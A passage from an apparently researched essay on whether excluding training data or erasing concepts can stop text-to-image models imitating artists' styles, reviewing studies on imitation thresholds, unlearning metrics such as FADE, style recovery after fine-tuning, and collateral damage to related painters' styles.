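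Duan and Chen (2026) remove most of this trade-off in *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward*. Their network, i2L, takes one or more pictures and directly outputs the weights of a LoRA adapter for the pictures' style. An image encoder turns the pictures into vectors. A transformer combines these with one learned query for each row or column of the adapter's matrices, and small decoders turn the results into the weights. During training, the example pictures and the target picture shared a style but showed different subjects, so the network could not succeed by copying the subject.

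Duan and Chen released versions of their method for three recent models: Z-Image, FLUX.2 and HiDream-O1. They used a CLIP score to measure how well pictures matched a written description of the style. The FLUX.2 version scored 25.57, compared with 22.99 for the best earlier method overall, but the HiDream-O1 version scored only 21.13. None of the tests measured resemblance to a particular living artist's work. But if the method also works for individual illustrators, a user with the right software will need only one picture and no training run.

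Artists can try to prevent this by altering their pictures before they post them. Tools such as Glaze make small changes that people hardly notice but that interfere with what a model learns from the picture. Kang and colleagues tested six protection methods on 300 artworks, training an adapter for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one protected picture at a time. They set the passing score at the point where raters judged that about half of the imitations had lost the style or become too distorted to use.

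Protection varied widely between artworks. When the average visibility of the changes was limited, using the same settings for every picture left 17.8% of artworks, and 48.4% of the hardest quarter, below the pass mark on CSD. Kang and colleagues' method, which predicts how much protection each picture needs, reduced these figures to 3.8% and 3.0%. However, no setting protects many artworks if the imitator first cleans the pictures with a strong purification method. Artists also can't alter copies of their work that other people have already saved.

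### Removing data and suppressing outputs

These experiments show how easily someone can put a style back. Bogen and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that exclusion or erasure can guarantee its absence. They argue that people use "machine unlearning" for two goals. *Removal* means that particular data have no influence on the model, which usually requires training a new one without them. *Suppression* means making an unwanted output less likely, either by changing the model's weights or by filtering its inputs and outputs. In these terms, data exclusion is removal and concept erasure is suppression.

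Removal works on things a developer can list, such as the files that contain a certain painting. A developer can't list a style this way because it is a pattern across many files, including other people's pictures. Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man as an example. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of the character and still leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything to do with comics, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue might work, but the model would lose far more than anyone intended. Deciding how much to remove is even harder for a painter's style.

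Suppression can target the style itself, but it may require the developer to keep the work that the artist wanted removed. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, and has probably learned to do so from pictures of him. A filter for Rutkowski's style would likewise need examples of his work. An artist might gladly supply them to prevent imitation, but might not if they object to any use of their work.

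Neither method controls what users supply to the model. Bogen and colleagues describe how a model can behave as if it still had the removed knowledge when a user includes that knowledge in the prompt. An adapter trained on an artist's pictures lets a model imitate the artist's style in much the same way.

The argument rules out a guarantee that exclusion or erasure will protect a style, but either may still help. Bogen and colleagues accept that removing data may make similar outputs less likely, and that courts or regulators might treat imperfect suppression as good enough for some purposes.

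### Protection against ordinary use

Supporters of exclusion and erasure can reply that most imitation is casual. Someone who types "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" may have copied the phrase from another user's prompt, whereas someone who makes an adapter has to want a particular style and find pictures of it. If most people only type prompts, a model that doesn't respond to the name will prevent most imitations, even if a determined user can still produce them. The 93,000 prompts that MIT Technology Review reported show that casual use was common in 2022, but not what share of users did more than type prompts.

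This reply is weaker when people share adapters, because one person can train an adapter for everyone else to use. The Rutkowski generator that Harrison Dupré described was an early case. Changing the default also does little for artists whom the model already can't imitate by name. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* tested simple prompts on three popular models in 2024 and found a high risk of copying for only about 20% of its 372 artists. For the rest, who were also prolific and in many cases famous, adapters were probably the greater threat.

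A company that runs a model on its own servers can forbid adapters and add other controls. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its new image generator could imitate some artists when prompted with their names, and said it had added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks on prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images. On prompts designed to break the rules, the main model showed a prohibited image 1.09% of the time. The categories tested included sexual content, hate and violence, but the card gives no figure for artists' styles. Styles might be harder to police, since a monitor would have to distinguish Rutkowski's style from ordinary fantasy illustration.

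Hosted services can also make imitation easier. Meta's image generator, Muse Image, lets users tag an Instagram account in a prompt. A photographer reports in Digital Camera World's *Instagram’s controversial AI won’t just copy your face* that the generator copied their style when they tagged their own account while logged in to it.

The request failed from a different account because the photographer had turned off the setting that lets others reuse the content. Meta AI suggested describing the style in words instead and offered to match it from the description. The setting stopped other users from using the photographer's pictures through the tag, but it didn't rule out imitation.

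The objection that artists never consented remains valid even if anyone can still make an adapter. Goh Wei Choon, an illustrator in Singapore, says in CNA Lifestyle's *AI can make art in seconds* that his main objection to generative AI is that it scrapes artists' work without permission. Writing about personal data, Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs may not address the problem if the problem is that someone never agreed to the data's use.

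Ren and colleagues' results also strengthen the complaint, because they weaken the excuse that a model has to learn from millions of artworks before it can draw in an artist's style. If a developer leaves the work out, whoever later trains an adapter on it is responsible for that use. Kenny agreed to the use of his 11 pictures. An adapter trained on the same pictures without his permission would imitate him just as well, but he would have a complaint against its maker.

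## How completely each approach removes the style

Anyone who has an artist's pictures can train a released model to imitate the style, so the developer controls only what the model draws before someone trains it further. If the developer excludes the artist's work, the model still learns from any copies the filters missed and from other people's similar work. Erasing the style afterwards may leave in place everything the model learned from the artist, even if prompting with the artist's name no longer produces the style.

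### How many missed copies are too many

No filter catches every copy of an artist's work, but a model may not learn to imitate an artist from a few pictures. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, the final version of their Van Gogh study, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many pictures a model needs, a number they call the imitation threshold.

The direct way to find it would be to train a series of models on different numbers of one artist's pictures. The researchers estimated that this could cost $10 million for a single artist. Instead they compared many artists within one finished model. If the model imitates artists who have more than about 300 pictures in the training data, but not those who have fewer, the threshold is about 300. They worked as follows:

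1. They chose 400 classical and 400 modern artists, from artists with no pictures in the training data to artists with a great many.
2. They searched the training captions for each artist's name, and used a style classifier with up to ten reference pictures to discard pictures that didn't show the style.
3. They generated 1,000 pictures for each artist from five prompts, such as "A painting in the style of" and the name.
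4. They measured how similar these were to the ten closest training pictures by that artist, using an encoder trained on artistic style.
5. They sorted the artists by number of training pictures and ran an algorithm that finds where the average similarity suddenly rises.

| Model | Training data | Threshold, classical artists | Threshold, modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 416 | 412 |
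| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B-en | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B-en | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 330 | 292 |

On these figures, exclusion can stop a model from imitating an artist by name even if the filter misses some pictures. Suppose an illustrator has 1,000 captioned pictures in the data. A filter that finds 80% of them leaves 200, just below every threshold in the table. Van Gogh is much harder to remove because he has about 213,000. A filter that missed only one in 500 would leave more than 400, enough for the Stable Diffusion models to imitate him. Exclusion should therefore work better for most living illustrators than for the famous painters researchers often test.

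However, the thresholds count only pictures whose captions contain the artist's name, and a developer can find most of those with a caption search. They leave out uncredited reposts, which are the hardest copies to find. A model can still learn the artist's look from these reposts, though not the name, and a user may then get that look by describing it.

Images under a variant of an artist's name help the model learn the name. Stable Diffusion 1.1 imitated the painter Nicolas Toussaint Charlet unusually well for an artist with only 78 images under his full name, which Verma and colleagues attribute to another 533 images under "Nicolas Toussaint". Wilhelm von Kaulbach has 81 images under his full name and 978 under "Von Kaulbach". The text encoder can also give similar vectors to names that differ by a letter, as it does for the actress Thandiwe Newton, whose name often appears as Thandie.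 A developer who searches for only one spelling may therefore think an artist is below the threshold when the model has hundreds more images to learn from.

The evidence can't place the thresholds much more precisely than "a few hundred" images. In the October 2024 version of the study, the figures for Stable Diffusion 1.1 were 112 for classical artists and 198 for modern ones. The final version compares generated pictures with the ten closest training pictures instead of all of them, and averages the threshold over 1,000 random samples of artists. With these changes, the classical figure nearly tripled, while the modern one barely moved. The published standard errors of 1 to 4 images apply only to the average over those samples and don't account for such changes in method.

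Two tests offer some independent support for a threshold of this size. In the 2024 version, an art expert rated generated pictures for 20 artists, half below the estimated threshold and half above. The expert's judgments agreed with the threshold 95% of the time, though the test relied on one person and used the older estimates. For the final version, Verma and colleagues also trained models on different numbers of pictures of concepts the models had not seen before, and found thresholds within about 10% of their estimates. This is stronger evidence because they changed the number of pictures themselves instead of comparing artists who may differ in other ways.

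The method gives a threshold for art styles in general, not for any one artist. It assumes that every picture contributes equally to what the model learns, and that one artist with 300 pictures is as easy to learn as another. A model might need fewer pictures to learn the style of an illustrator whose work is very uniform and well labelled, as Rutkowski's was. The threshold also isn't a fixed share of the training data, since the model trained on the smallest collection had the highest thresholds for styles. A developer can't simply apply the numbers to a new model with a different text encoder and machine-written captions.

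Falling below the threshold doesn't answer the consent argument, since the developer has still trained on the pictures that remain.

### Erased models beside models trained without the style

Artists can't tell from a threshold whether erasure works as well as exclusion. Cho and colleagues compared the two directly, using the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all of the benchmark's styles to make a base model, and trained retain-only models on the same pictures without the Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh styles. They then erased each painter's style separately from the base model with four methods: ESD, EraseDiff, SalUn and Scissorhands.

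They judged the results partly with a style classifier, which gives unlearning accuracy, and partly with FADE. For a prompt c, FADE is:

FADE = E_retain log [ p_retain(x|c) / p_erased(x|c) ] + E_erased log [ p_erased(x|c) / p_retain(x|c) ]

The first average is over pictures x generated by the retain-only model, and the second is over pictures generated by the erased model. Each term is a KL divergence, the same measure of distance that concept ablation is designed to reduce. FADE is zero if both models generate every picture with the same probability, and it has no upper limit.

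A model can have perfect unlearning accuracy and still have a high FADE. Suppose that, when asked for a dog in Van Gogh's style, a retain-only model draws a wavy blue dog 90% of the time and a plain one 10% of the time, and an erased model does the reverse. Neither draws anything like a Van Gogh, but the FADE between them is about 3.5. If the erased model draws the plain dog 99% of the time, FADE rises to about 6.0.

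Calculating these probabilities exactly would take too long for a diffusion model, so Cho and colleagues estimated them from noise predictions. They added noise to a picture and compared how well each model predicted it:

first term ≈ E Σₜ γₜ ( ‖ε − ε̂_erased(zₜ, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_retain(zₜ, t, c)‖² )

Here γₜ is a weight set by the noise schedule, and the sum runs over 100 time steps. The second term swaps the roles of the two models. If the erased model predicts the noise much worse on the retain-only model's pictures, it would rarely generate those pictures itself.

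The full results follow. The FADE figures in the retain-only rows compare two retain-only models trained with different random seeds, and show how much difference chance alone makes.

| Painter | Model | Unlearning accuracy | Retain accuracy | FID | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Base | 0% | 98% | 49.0 | 84.4 |
| Monet | Retain-only | 100% | 93% | 49.8 | 0.27 |
| Monet | ESD | 100% | 75% | 63.0 | 180.9 |
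| Monet | EraseDiff | 99% | 72% | 72.7 | 334.7 |
| Monet | SalUn | 74% | 87% | 60.1 | 214.6 |
| Monet | Scissorhands | 77% | 45% | 109.3 | 171.6 |
| Picasso | Base | 0% | 98% | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Picasso | Retain-only | 99% | 93% | 49.8 | 1.03 |
| Picasso | ESD | 100% | 81% | 67.4 | 176.3 |
| Picasso | EraseDiff | 100% | 76% | 74.6 | 341.5 |
| Picasso | SalUn | 89% | 92% | 62.4 | 213.3 |
| Picasso | Scissorhands | 97% | 70% | 91.0 | 186.2 |
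| Van Gogh | Base | 0% | 98% | 49.0 | 108.2 |
| Van Gogh | Retain-only | 99% | 93% | 49.8 | 1.92 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 100% | 72% | 67.8 | 209.4 |
| Van Gogh | EraseDiff | 98% | 66% | 78.9 | 327.8 |
| Van Gogh | SalUn | 26% | 94% | 59.0 | 216.9 |
| Van Gogh | Scissorhands | 88% | 51% | 102.4 | 149.2 |

ESD looks as good as exclusion on unlearning accuracy, since the classifier no longer recognised any of the three painters after ESD. But ESD roughly doubled the distance from the retain-only model, which was trained without those painters, and every other erasure method increased it too. By this measure, the original model is closer to the retain-only model than any erased model is, even though it still imitates all three painters.

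This is because the retain-only models drew a consistent wrong style for each painter, while the models erased with ESD and EraseDiff tended to draw pictures with no particular style. In the retain-only models, "Monet" produced broad mixtures of red and blue watercolour, "Picasso" wavy backgrounds in dark brown and blue, and "Van Gogh" cooler blues.

Cho and colleagues also tested language models and found the same contrast. They asked models about invented authors, including what one author's father did for a living. Models trained without the answer made sensible guesses, such as dermatologist or videographer, and often made the same ones. Some of the models that had the answer erased after training repeated a single word, such as "narratives", over and over. Most erasure methods do not try to reproduce the answer a model would give if it had never seen the fact.

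### What the retain-only models had already seen

The retain-only models in this comparison had probably been trained on plenty of Van Gogh's work. Cho and colleagues made the base models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the retain-only models almost certainly started from it too. Their FID was 49.8, against 49.0 for the base model, and a model trained from scratch on roughly 20,000 pictures would be unlikely to score so close. If they did start from it, they had the same weakness as the substitute used in *TILDE*, and leaving Van Gogh out of the fine-tuning removed only the benchmark's version of his style.

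That version isn't his own work either. The benchmark consists of synthetic pictures of dogs, towers, sandwiches and other subjects in each style. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) describes it as about 24,400 images: 400 in each of 60 styles, and 400 "seed" images with no style. (Cho and colleagues count 50 styles.) Every set has 20 pictures of each of the same 20 subjects, which suggests that the styled sets are all restylings of the same 400 seed images. The classifier therefore recognises one particular imitation of Van Gogh.

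The retain-only model scored 99% unlearning accuracy for Van Gogh, even though Stable Diffusion had already been trained on his work. There are two possible explanations. Fine-tuning on the other styles may have weakened what Stable Diffusion had learned about his name. Or the model may still have drawn something of Van Gogh's own style, which a classifier trained on the benchmark's version failed to recognise. Cho and colleagues judged from the pictures that the style was wrong, but their description of wavy patterns and a lot of blue doesn't show which explanation is right.

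The consistent wrong style may also be partly a product of the benchmark. Nearly all of its pictures have a strong style, and its prompts follow the form "An image of [subject] in [name] style". A model fine-tuned on these pictures learns to apply some style whenever a prompt has that form. If the name wasn't in its training data, it will probably produce a mixture of the styles that were. A general model trained without one illustrator's work has also been trained on many ordinary photographs, so an unfamiliar name might have no effect on its pictures. It would then behave more like the erased models, and the gap in FADE could be much smaller.

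The retain-only models were also fine-tuned without any of the three painters, while each erased model had lost only one. This may explain most of the retain-only models' lower retain accuracy, 93% against 98% for the base model, if the styles they were meant to keep included the other two painters. It could also have changed what they drew for the painter being tested, since a model trained without Van Gogh but with Monet might have drawn something closer to Monet.

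The erased models still differ from the retain-only ones in FADE by far more than the variation between random seeds, and people can see the differences in the pictures. But the model had already learned from these painters before fine-tuning, so the comparison only shows how erasure differs from leaving a style out of fine-tuning, not how it differs from excluding an artist altogether.

### Whether an artist should care about the difference

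An artist who wants the imitations to stop has little reason to care whether the model draws a red watercolour or a plain picture instead. By that standard ESD succeeded, because the classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in none of the pictures prompted with his name. After SalUn, it still recognised his style in 74% of such pictures. Yet the two methods had almost the same FADE, 217 and 209, so FADE is a poor measure of whether the imitations have stopped.

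Scissorhands had the lowest FADE of the four methods for Monet and Van Gogh, but it also did the most damage. Its FID was above 100 for both painters, and many of the other styles were no longer recognisable. A low FADE is therefore not enough reason to choose a method.

A low FADE doesn't resolve the consent argument either. Resemblance to a retain-only model would matter to a court or regulator that wanted the data to have no effect on the model's behaviour. It would also matter to anyone who wanted to conceal a removal, because users can tell which names were erased if the model draws plain pictures only for those names. Few artists would mind people knowing that their names had been erased, and some might be glad of it.

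Artists should take FADE seriously mainly because classifiers can be wrong. A model's pictures can change just enough to get past a classifier and still imitate the artist. Cho and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model, whose score on a standard test improved greatly after erasure even though it still gave the original answers word for word. ESD's perfect score on styles also depends on how the pictures are judged. In the *TILDE* experiments, which used a general vision-language model as the judge, ESD's unlearning accuracy was 55% or 70%, depending on the version, for a set of styles that included Monet and Van Gogh. The set-ups differed, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap, but a developer shouldn't rely on one classifier.

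FADE doesn't solve this problem, because it measures difference of any kind. A high value can mean that the erased model still draws the artist's style, as with SalUn, or that it draws something bland. The measurements also came from prompts that named the style, so they don't show whether the model would still produce it from a description. For an artist, a better test would have people compare the pictures with the artist's real work, as Gandikota and colleagues did, and include prompts that describe the style without naming the artist.

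### Using erasure to predict the effect of exclusion

Murata and colleagues had a practical reason to want erased models that behave like retrained ones. They wanted to find out which style in the training data had contributed most to a given picture, which could help in deciding how to pay artists. In principle, a developer can train one model on everything and another without each style, then check which omission makes the picture least likely. For picture x, prompt c and style k:

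influence of k = ELBO(x | c, full model) − ELBO(x | c, model without k)

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a lower limit on the log-probability that a model assigns to a picture. Like FADE, it is calculated from how well the model removes noise. Training a separate model for every style is slow, so Murata and colleagues replaced each retrained model with an erased one and tested whether the two gave the same result.

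One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all 60 benchmark styles, then made 16 models that each left out one style and 16 that each had one style erased. It used each set of models to rank the 16 styles by their influence on 320 generated pictures. The two sets agreed on the most influential style for 45.6% of the pictures, compared with about 6% for guessing and 33.8% for choosing the most similar style by CLIP similarity. Erasure therefore reproduced only part of the effect of leaving a style out.

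Murata and colleagues got closer agreement on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. Here they trained the leave-one-out models from scratch, so those models had never seen the missing object. Their main erasure method, which steers noisy pictures of the erased object towards similar pictures of other objects, agreed with these models 72.7% of the time. A version based on ESD agreed only 61.9% of the time, less than the 66.2% for the CLIP comparison, which involved no erasure. Even in this clean test, ESD evidently does something different from removing training data. Objects are easier to separate than styles, though, so the result may not apply to painters' styles.

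For styles, Murata and colleagues used a method related to concept ablation, which kept the subject of the prompt but replaced the description of the unwanted style with a description of another, usually similar, style. When they chose the other style at random, agreement was 44.7%, which differed from the result with a similar style by only about three pictures in 320. When they removed the style description without replacing it, agreement fell to 40.0%, 18 pictures below the result with a similar style. This fits the finding that models trained without a style draw a different one instead of a neutral picture, although the 18-picture gap could be partly chance.

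The evaluation prompts described styles with words such as "impasto" and "energetic composition" instead of naming them. This is closer to the case that worries artists most, in which a user describes the style without naming the artist. But none of the 16 styles belongs to a named artist. They include Cubism, Byzantine and Crayon, and several share the same descriptive words. The leave-one-out models for styles also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they have the same weakness as Cho and colleagues' retain-only models. Murata and colleagues warn against using their erasure method where someone needs proof that data are gone.

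### Erased styles that come back

A style missing from a model's pictures may return after further training. Cho and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025), a study of text-to-image models, as evidence that a model can pass a classifier's test and still retain knowledge of a style, which can resurface later. They also cite it, along with work on language models, for the finding that training on related or even unrelated data can bring back what a developer has erased.

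Suriyakumar and colleagues saw celebrities and objects that had been erased with ESD return after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, but they didn't test styles. If styles can return the same way, someone who fine-tunes a model on photographs of their dog could restore a painter's erased style without knowing that anyone had removed it.

A plausible reason that fine-tuning can bring back an erased style is that erasure usually makes small changes to a model that took far longer to train, and leaves much of its ability to draw the style in place. The fine-tuning loss measures how well the model predicts noise in the new pictures, and doesn't penalize it for responding to the artist's name, so the link between the name and the style can re-form as the weights change. People have also recovered erased styles deliberately.

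Exclusion should keep the style out more reliably than erasure when the model is trained further. If a model never learned from an artist's work, training it on photographs of dogs can't bring that work back. Either kind of model will learn the style if the new training pictures include the artist's own. Exclusion has less of an advantage if the developer missed many copies of the work, since the model may then have learned part of the style. The advantage is also smaller for a painter with many imitators, because the imitators' pictures stay in the data.

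A company that keeps its weights private can erase the style again after every update and test the new version with the artist's name before releasing it. If it has published the weights, someone else's fine-tuning may bring the style back, even if the erasure worked at release.

### How few of the artists are alive

Almost none of this evidence concerns the people asking for removal. All three painters in Cho and colleagues' comparison are dead, and Murata and colleagues tested no individual artists. The studies of ESD and concept ablation name four artists who were working at the time: Kelly McKernan, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and Greg Rutkowski. The later AGE study reused the ESD targets. UCE's tests on 1,000 artists probably included more living people, but the results are averages over large groups.

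Averages are a particular problem because the evidence conflicts on McKernan, the only living artist with separate results. GPT-5 still recognised McKernan's style after ESD-x, in contrast to the human ratings for all five targets combined.

There is even less evidence on exclusion. The imitation thresholds come from groups of 400 artists, so they can't show what would happen if a developer left out one of them. Many working illustrators probably have hundreds or thousands of captioned pictures in the training data, compared with 213,000 for Van Gogh. For these illustrators, a filter that misses a few copies may still be enough to stop the artist's name from producing the style, and erasure may have less to remove. Tests on Monet and Van Gogh can't show whether either is true.

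## Damage to related styles and to the model as a whole

Removing Rutkowski's style can make the model worse at imitating other fantasy painters, including some who never asked for removal. Erasure changes weights that the model also uses for other artists, and exclusion can discard other artists' pictures along with his.

### How erasing one name affects others

Cross-attention uses the same matrices for every word of every prompt. Take one of these matrices, W, and an artist's name with text vector c. Suppose the developer trains the output Wc towards a target y by reducing ‖Wc − y‖². With a learning rate r, one training step changes the matrix by

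ΔW = −2r(Wc − y)cᵀ

Another artist's name, with text vector d, goes through the same matrix, so its output changes too:

ΔW d = −2r(c·d)(Wc − y)

The output for the other artist's name moves in the same direction as the output for the erased artist's name. If the vectors for the two names, c and d, both have length 1 and c·d is 0.8, it moves 80% as far. Real erasure methods train many layers on noise predictions, so the proportions won't follow this calculation exactly, but names with similar vectors will still tend to move together. CLIP was trained to match captions with pictures, so painters whose work looks alike are likely to have similar vectors.

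Artists' styles also share features that the other layers produce. If a model uses the same weights to produce the short, broken brushstrokes of Van Gogh, Monet and Pissarro, a developer who weakens those strokes to remove Van Gogh's style weakens them for all three. ESD-u changes these layers, so using it to erase Van Gogh's style also removed parts of that style from pictures in many other artists' styles.

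Erasing one artist's style may also damage the styles of artists who have little in common with that artist. In CLIP's text encoder, every prompt begins with the same start marker, whose vector doesn't depend on the words after it. An update that changes the output for this marker can therefore affect any picture the model generates.

In *EraseBench*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) call such overlap "concept entanglement". They mapped which parts of a picture each word of the prompt influenced. In their example, "cat" and "elephant" influenced separate areas, but "snake" and "turtle" each influenced both animals.

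### Similar painters after an erasure

To measure the damage, Amara and colleagues erased 15 famous dead painters from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and tested whether the model could still imitate two similar painters for each. After erasing Monet, for example, they prompted the model for Pissarro and Sisley. They used more than ten prompts per painter and ten random seeds per prompt, and classified the resulting images with CLIP. They ran the same kind of test on ten objects, mostly animals, for instance by prompting for a cheetah after erasing "cat".

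Besides ESD and UCE, they tested three newer methods. MACE trains a LoRA adapter for each erased concept, then merges the adapters into the model. Receler adds small "eraser" layers after cross-attention. AdvUnlearn repeatedly searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. The table shows the share of pictures that CLIP classified as matching the prompt.

| Method | Erased painter | Similar painters | Similar objects |
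|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 72.3% | 69.1% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 61.0% | 82.7% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% | 66.4% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 40.3% | 65.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% | 65.4% |

Every method did proportionally more damage to similar painters than to similar objects. ESD cut recognition of similar painters by about 42% and of similar objects by 22%. Receler cut them by 67% and 23%. In the published examples, Malevich's geometric forms disappeared after the researchers erased Kandinsky, and Pissarro's style faded after they erased Monet.

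CLIP identifies individual artists poorly, and it recognised the similar painters in only 69% of the unedited model's pictures. But it scored every method in the same way, so a fall from 69% to 23% must reflect a large change in the pictures, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

People noticed a loss of quality even with UCE, the gentlest method. Eleven participants each compared 50 pairs of pictures showing concepts that the researchers had not erased. They preferred the unedited model's picture for overall quality 74% of the time and UCE's 10%, with no preference in the rest. The results combine all kinds of concept, so they don't show how people judged painters' styles.

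ESD did worse in this test than in the artist study by its developers, Gandikota and colleagues. They also showed participants pictures in the styles of artists they had not erased. Participants were more likely to take these for genuine works when the researchers used ESD-x than when they used a negative prompt or Safe Latent Diffusion. This suggests that ESD-x harmed other styles less than those two alternatives did, though the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes interferes with them.

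There is less evidence that concept ablation damages related styles. Kumari and colleagues show the damage to Monet's style in one example image and give no separate score for Monet. Their average scores for related styles hardly changed, so either the damage was rare or averaging hid it.

### Neighbours, or everyone?

*EraseBench* tested only similar painters, so it can't show whether their styles were damaged more than other artists' styles. It used objects to check for damage to unrelated things, and CLIP still recognised every hot-air balloon and house after the researchers erased "cat", "goat" or "seal". But a hot-air balloon is much easier to recognise than a Sisley, and its image could lose a lot of quality before CLIP failed to identify it.

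To see how far the damage spreads, Zhang and colleagues chose 24 other concepts for each erased one (eight closely related, eight moderately related and eight distant) and measured how much the pictures of each changed in content and style. If the change were spread evenly, each group would account for a third of it. For objects, closely related concepts accounted for 39% and distant ones for 29%. For artists' styles, the figures were 34.5% and 32.5%, which is nearly even.

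If this is right, a developer can't protect other artists just by listing the erased painter's closest neighbours as styles to keep. But the measure probably makes the damage look more even than it is. An edited model often produces a different composition from the same starting noise, and the measure counts that as change even if the style is intact. Such changes affect all three groups and push each group's share towards a third.

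### Kelly McKernan and 24 other artists

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the test most relevant to a working artist in *A Concept is More Than a Word*. They erased Kelly McKernan's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods, then used 960 prompts to check for damage to the styles of 24 other artists, including Thomas Kinkade, Michael Whelan and Kilian Eng. They also tested diversified unlearning, a change to the training prompts meant to reduce the damage.

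Their argument is that an artist's name alone is too crude a target. It stands for the artist's style but also for much that other artists share, such as painted figures or the idea of an artwork. Diversified unlearning combines the name e with a range of subjects k, and pairs each combination with the same subject and the anchor a:

loss = E ‖ε̂_new(k + e) − ε̂(k + a)‖²

The notation omits the latent and the time step, and E is the average over subjects. The researchers used 20 training prompts written by ChatGPT, one of which describes a fox with a bushy tail in McKernan's style. The fox appears on both sides of the loss, so in principle the model has to change only the style. UCE has no training pictures, so the researchers instead mixed 99.9% of the text vector for McKernan's name with 0.1% of the vectors for phrases such as "a painting".

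They measured the change in the pictures with LPIPS, which compares two pictures using the internal features of an image-recognition network. Identical pictures score 0. A successful erasure should change McKernan's pictures a lot and the other artists' pictures very little.

| Method | McKernan, standard | Others, standard | McKernan, diversified | Others, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
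| ESD | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| AP | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| AGE | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| ACE | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

AP is the predecessor of AGE. ACE is a newer method that also corrects the prediction the model makes without a prompt.

With the standard prompts, ESD changed the other artists' pictures 84% as much as McKernan's, as measured by LPIPS. However, LPIPS can't distinguish a lost style from a new composition. If a Kinkade cottage moves from the left of the picture to the right, the score is high even if the style is still recognisable. The figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how much of each style survived.

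Diversified unlearning reduced the change to other artists' pictures for all five methods, most of all for ESD. Part of the improvement may come from weaker erasure. The CLIP score, which measures how closely the pictures match the McKernan prompts and should be low after erasure, rose from 30.3 to 31.5 with ESD and from 30.7 to 33.3 with ACE. AP gives the clearest evidence of a real gain, because its score fell slightly while the other artists' pictures changed less.

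Pham and colleagues call the improvements for style relatively small. They point out that McKernan never painted a fox with a bushy tail, so a prompt for one may bring out little of the style being unlearned. They also warn that CLIP can score a picture that keeps the subject but loses the style higher than one that keeps the style but loses the subject.

An average over 24 artists may also hide damage to the styles most at risk. If the model lost the styles of the three or four artists most like McKernan and kept the other 20, the average might barely change. Kirbi Fagan's style would be a good one to test separately, because the ESD study chose Fagan as the human artist most like McKernan.

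The damage can grow quickly as removal requests accumulate. Pham and colleagues measured this for faces. After they erased one celebrity with ESD, a vision-language model rated pictures of 15 other celebrities 80 out of 100 for resemblance. After they erased ten, the score was 32. The score fell from 89 to 31 with UCE but stayed at about 75 with ACE, so some methods do much less damage than others as the number of erasures grows.

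### Separating a style from the scene

Because the damage spreads, Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't change the model's weights to remove a style. They instead propose *style purification*, which weakens the style while the model is generating an image, and only when someone requests that style. Their method, CAPE, is meant to identify which of the model's internal features belong to the style.

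To do this for a dragon in Van Gogh's style, CAPE uses three prompts:

- A, the dragon in Van Gogh's style
- P, a different scene in Van Gogh's style
- N, the dragon in another style

Features that A and P have in common should mostly reflect Van Gogh, and features that A and N have in common should mostly reflect the dragon. CAPE looks for directions u in the feature space that score highly on

score(u) = uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

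Here Σ_AP is the covariance between the features of A and P, which measures how much they vary together, and the other terms are defined the same way. A direction scores well if the two Van Gogh pictures share it and is penalised if the two dragons share it. The weight λ, set to 0.2, controls the size of this penalty. In principle, the penalty also applies to anything the two styles share, such as visible brushwork, so it should favour what is peculiar to Van Gogh.

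CAPE keeps the 15 best directions. While the model generates an image, CAPE subtracts them from the keys and values in self-attention, more strongly in the parts of the image where the style is strongest.

The researchers tested seven artists' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including those of Van Gogh and the living painter Adrian Ghenie, with three prompts and five random seeds for each style. CLIP recognised 97.5% of the things named in the prompts after CAPE, 97.3% after MACE and 93.4% after ESD-x. CAPE also changed texture and brushwork more than any other method. However, the CLIP score for how well the pictures matched the artist's name fell by only 3.0 points after CAPE, compared with 4.3 for ESD-x and 4.9 for MACE. CAPE seems good at preserving the scene, but it's less clear that it removes the style as well as the alternatives do.

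The penalty made almost no difference. The match with the artist's name fell by 2.7 points with it and 2.6 without it, and the chosen directions responded to content about equally strongly either way. Subtracting random directions instead lowered the match by 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the penalty's small effect to the fact that style and content share so much structure inside the model. An apple in Van Gogh's style, for instance, differs from one in Monet's in shape as well as brushwork.

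CAPE's main advantage for other artists is that it leaves the weights alone and does nothing unless someone requests the protected style, so a prompt for Monet should give the same picture as before. The main tests measured how well the scene survived and did not check other artists' styles. A service would have to recognise requests that describe the protected style without naming the artist. If it applied CAPE to every prompt for swirling brushstrokes, it would affect other painters' styles too. Anyone who has the weights can leave CAPE out.

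### Why whole-model scores miss the damage

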